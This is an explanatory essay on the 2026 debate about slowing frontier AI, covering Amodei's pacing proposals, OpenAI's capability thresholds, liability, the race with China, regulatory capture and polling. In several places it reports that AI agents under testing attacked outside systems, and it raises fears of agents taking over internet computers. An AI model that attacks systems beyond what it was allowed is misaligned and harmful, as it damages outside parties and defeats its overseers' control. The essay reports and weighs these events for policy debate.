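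On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The company heads were Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and they will take control in 2027.

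On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. OpenAI published its own proposal for limits the same day. By early December there was still no federal law on the pace of AI.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In January 2026, he still complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that some people had demanded extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it.

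By mid-2026 Amodei had become more worried. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he observed that within four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also wanted governments to have the authority to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems.

He gave two reasons for his September proposal. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought that researchers finally had models worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

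Proactionaries make a similar case for trial and error. Amodei wanted to learn from real systems, and a failure that people survived helped to persuade him. Waiting for such a failure was reasonable only if a small failure was likely to come before a large one, and he had no guarantee of that in 2023.

His account of 2023 also overlooks that the extra time could have gone to laws, inspection bodies and international agreements, which take years to establish but can be started without an advanced model to study. In September he regretted that "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A six-month pause would have been too short to finish this work, but governments could have begun it while the danger was lower.

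A slowdown may also suit a company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's proposals, but it doesn't weaken his evidence.

### No further until it is safe

The 2025 statement on superintelligence is the clearest precautionary position in the debate. Its supporters recommend a ban on development until researchers have shown that superintelligence would be safe. That condition makes the statement similar to the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle. Supporters argue that nobody knows how to control a machine far more capable than people, and that nobody could correct a failure afterwards.

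Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that even if researchers could make a superintelligence share human goals, people might end up handing control of the future to it. In *AI #197*, he argues that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one without a good plan for that.

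Sunstein's objection, that strict precaution forbids every option, is weaker here than in many other cases because the statement's signatories want to forbid only one kind of future system. People could still use existing AI to design vaccines. But the condition for lifting the ban could be very hard to meet. AI researchers disagree strongly about the danger, and a few determined sceptics might prevent a consensus for decades. If the ban never ended, it could cause what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation.

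OpenAI has adopted a milder precautionary rule. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

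This puts the burden of proof on developers, but only at the thresholds, so everything depends on where those are and how anyone measures them. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text that is N pieces long, then

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

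Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). How well a model predicts text is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. OpenAI measures perplexity after the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Later training can teach the same model to act on its own for hours, which may make it much more dangerous without lowering its perplexity. UA.News adds that OpenAI does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

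### Liability instead of pacing

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave an answer closer to Max More's. In September he replied to Amodei by recommending product liability over a slowdown. On this view, companies should release their systems, pay for any harm they cause and improve the next version. This assumes that most failures will be small enough for courts to handle. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed whether liability would be enough and how many cancer cures might be lost to an eighteen-month pause.

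Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives. Bankruptcy also limits how much a company can lose, and it would do the same under More's proposals.

Musk said research probably won't slow, but companies could keep new abilities out of public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against criminals who misuse a public model, but it wouldn't have prevented the summer's attacks, which came from agents that companies were still testing. Monitoring after release would also have started too late to prevent those attacks.

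More's proactionary principle might support a slowdown if the danger is as large as some developers say. He would consider restrictions when a possible harm is both severe and significantly likely. According to the Associated Press, Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". He wasn't speaking only of extinction, but a similar probability of catastrophe would meet both of More's conditions. A proactionary opponent of a slowdown therefore has to argue that the estimate is far too high or that slowing development wouldn't reduce the risk.

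### How much does waiting cost?

Several people who want to slow AI down are techno-optimists. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Altman announced OpenAI's limits with the words "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more". Both expect enormous benefits and want to develop AI somewhat more slowly to secure them.

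An optimist who recommends acceleration must also assume that haste adds little danger or that delay would do more harm than it prevented. The best reason to hurry is that AI might prevent deaths. At the worldwide death rate that Bostrom cites, roughly 93 million people would die during an eighteen-month pause. Even if AI would have saved all of them, which is implausible, the pause would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of all eight billion people dying by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

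The actual loss from pacing would be smaller, partly because doctors and biologists could keep using existing models while developers made the next ones safer. A strict pause on all AI research would cause a larger loss, but none of Amodei's first three steps requires one.

Optimists argue more convincingly that advanced AI can help with defence. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best protections against AI that is built carelessly or used for attacks. Altman and Brockman also cite defence against cyberattacks as a reason to continue. Organisations that learn of a weakness early can fix it before criminals find it. In early December, for example, the US government and companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI urged everyone to move quickly to new encryption methods, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

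But replacing encryption across the world's computers is slow, however quickly researchers find the weakness. If attackers gained the same ability within months, many systems would still be vulnerable. Slower AI development would help the defenders in this case, because people need time to install a protection after someone invents it.

### Building first because others will

Inevitabilists recommend building a dangerous technology before someone worse does. Anthropic's founders had a version of this argument from the beginning. In September Amodei wrote that declining to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In January he had called humanity's passage through the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", but in the same essay he said that belief in inevitable doom was false and self-fulfilling, so he considers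 the technology inevitable but not a disastrous outcome.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes Anthropic can make the whole industry safer by succeeding with good practices that others then copy, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that a company in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to influence the race, and he thinks even its best practices are far from adequate.

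Companies face the same problem as in the race between two developers. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could help by giving each company some evidence that the others were keeping their promises.

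Agreement with China is harder. Trump refused to slow down because, he said, "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei also fears a Chinese lead, so he combines pacing with tighter controls on chip exports and measures against copying American models. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones. If American companies reach a given level of ability a year later and Chinese companies don't slow down at all, the United States loses a year of its lead. Its lead is therefore too short to allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

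However, ChinaTalk expects Chinese companies to slow down as well, because they train their models on the answers of American ones and copy methods that others have already shown to work. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

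Limits on computing power would reduce the US lead more, though by less than one might expect. Each further improvement requires several times as much computing as the last. If a tenfold increase produces one step in ability, a company that gives up half its computing power loses only about 30% of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, even without a treaty. That seems plausible for a delay of several months, but a two-year delay would give Chinese companies more time to get better chips and develop their own methods.

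The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between unequal rivals. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether a prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that catastrophe would be worse, but a shortage of chips doesn't have the same effect. The article criticises Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

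If that model is right, evidence of danger may do more than export controls to make restraint possible. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could be used to share some of that evidence. Chip controls might still matter because they affect how quickly those who are behind can catch up, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to think the talk of safety is a trick.

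Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model doesn't bring military domination by itself, because factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is a serious problem for the argument that AI's power is a reason to race, because losing control of a more powerful system would be worse.

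### Pacing by law

Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but rejects the idea that the industry should supervise itself. He thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. This premise is techno-progressive, and it implies that public authorities should control the pace. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all leading developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

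By November, Amodei had moved closer to this position. He wants a federal law that covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most powerful models. States could set stricter rules. The table compares the main proposals for slowing development.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
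| Anthropic's own delay | The main training of its next flagship model moves from November to January, or later if security work is unfinished | It binds nobody else, and smaller experiments continue |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the access of employees check whether a company keeps its promises | They slow nothing unless the promises do |
| A waiting period | For 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a much more powerful new model to improve later ones | Safety research is exempt, and it can be hard to separate from other research |
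| A limit on computing | A company may spend only so much computing power on making models more capable | Better methods need less computing power |
| Capability thresholds, which Amodei prefers to a limit on computing | A company may not train or deploy a model above a set level without certain safeguards | A regulator has to measure the abilities and choose the level |
| Agreement with China | Governments start with AI-assisted biological weapons and might eventually agree to a full pause | Neither side can yet check the other's rate of progress |

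Six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. Even at the fastest rate of learning in Bostrom's timing scenarios, a six-week delay would reduce a 20% risk only to about 17%. The delay has some value as evidence that a leading company can stop briefly without collapsing. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

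The waiting period could have a larger effect if AI really starts to speed up its own development. Suppose it takes 12 months to build the next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. Ten generations would take 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, or about 24 months altogether. If developers had to wait three months between generations before continuing, the same ten would take about 51 months. The wait adds only a quarter to the first year, but it prevents the later generations from arriving within days of one another. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. (In practice the effect would be smaller, because developers could go on using the older model while they waited.)

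An inspector inside the company could check a limit on self-improvement much more easily than a foreign government could. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect from a distance. Amodei's model for an international speed limit is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see what a data centre is computing. A treaty limiting self-improvement would therefore need inspectors on the ground, and neither country has offered to admit them.

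Critics also suspect that the companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the worry that a slowdown would strengthen the largest laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The suspicion grew in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are arguing about AI openly and most of them distrust the companies.

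Tabarrok is right that public attention makes regulatory capture harder, but agencies outlast that attention. Rules that apply only above a high threshold of capability would be less of a threat to smaller companies. Amodei also wants to let states go further than federal rules and to keep companies liable even when they comply with those rules, which makes his plan look less like a way to protect Anthropic. The leading companies would still benefit, though, if a limit kept every company in its current rank.

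### What if superintelligence is not coming soon?

Some people doubt the debate's premise that AI will get much better. In August 2025 the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *The New Yorker* that simply making models larger had stopped producing the dramatic gains of earlier years, and that newer training methods were improving them more modestly.

AI has improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge were reported to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz says in *AI #196* that Anthropic has cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A sceptic can answer that mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check every step, and that the same methods might fail where nobody can immediately tell whether an answer is right.

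If the sceptics are right, a ban on superintelligence would do little harm, because nobody was about to build it. Broad limits on computing would do more harm, since they would also hold back ordinary improvements in medicine and software. But the agents that attacked outside systems in the summer were not superintelligent, so someone who expects AI to stall can still want companies to secure their tests and report their accidents.

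### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls in the United States usually find that most people favour caution. When Gallup asked about 3,100 adults in April and May 2025 to choose between two policies, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. About four in five respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

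The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, and its 64% combines two groups. People who want proof of safety first agree with the strong version of the precautionary principle, while people who want superhuman AI never to be developed favour relinquishment.

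*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the elections of 3 November 2026, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The poll shows that voters care about the subject but not which policy they want, since someone who dislikes a data centre next door may have given the same answer as someone who fears extinction.

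The results depend heavily on the choices offered. Gallup made people choose between speed and rules, without mentioning delayed cures or the possibility that China would continue. Both 2025 surveys also came before the events that changed Amodei's mind. Polls can't show whether an international slowdown is possible or whether faster progress would make people safer, because those are factual questions on which most respondents have no special knowledge. Polls are more relevant to techno-progressives, who think the public should decide how much risk to accept. For that purpose, a poll would have to give people estimates of the danger and of the benefits they would lose, then ask how long they would be willing to wait.
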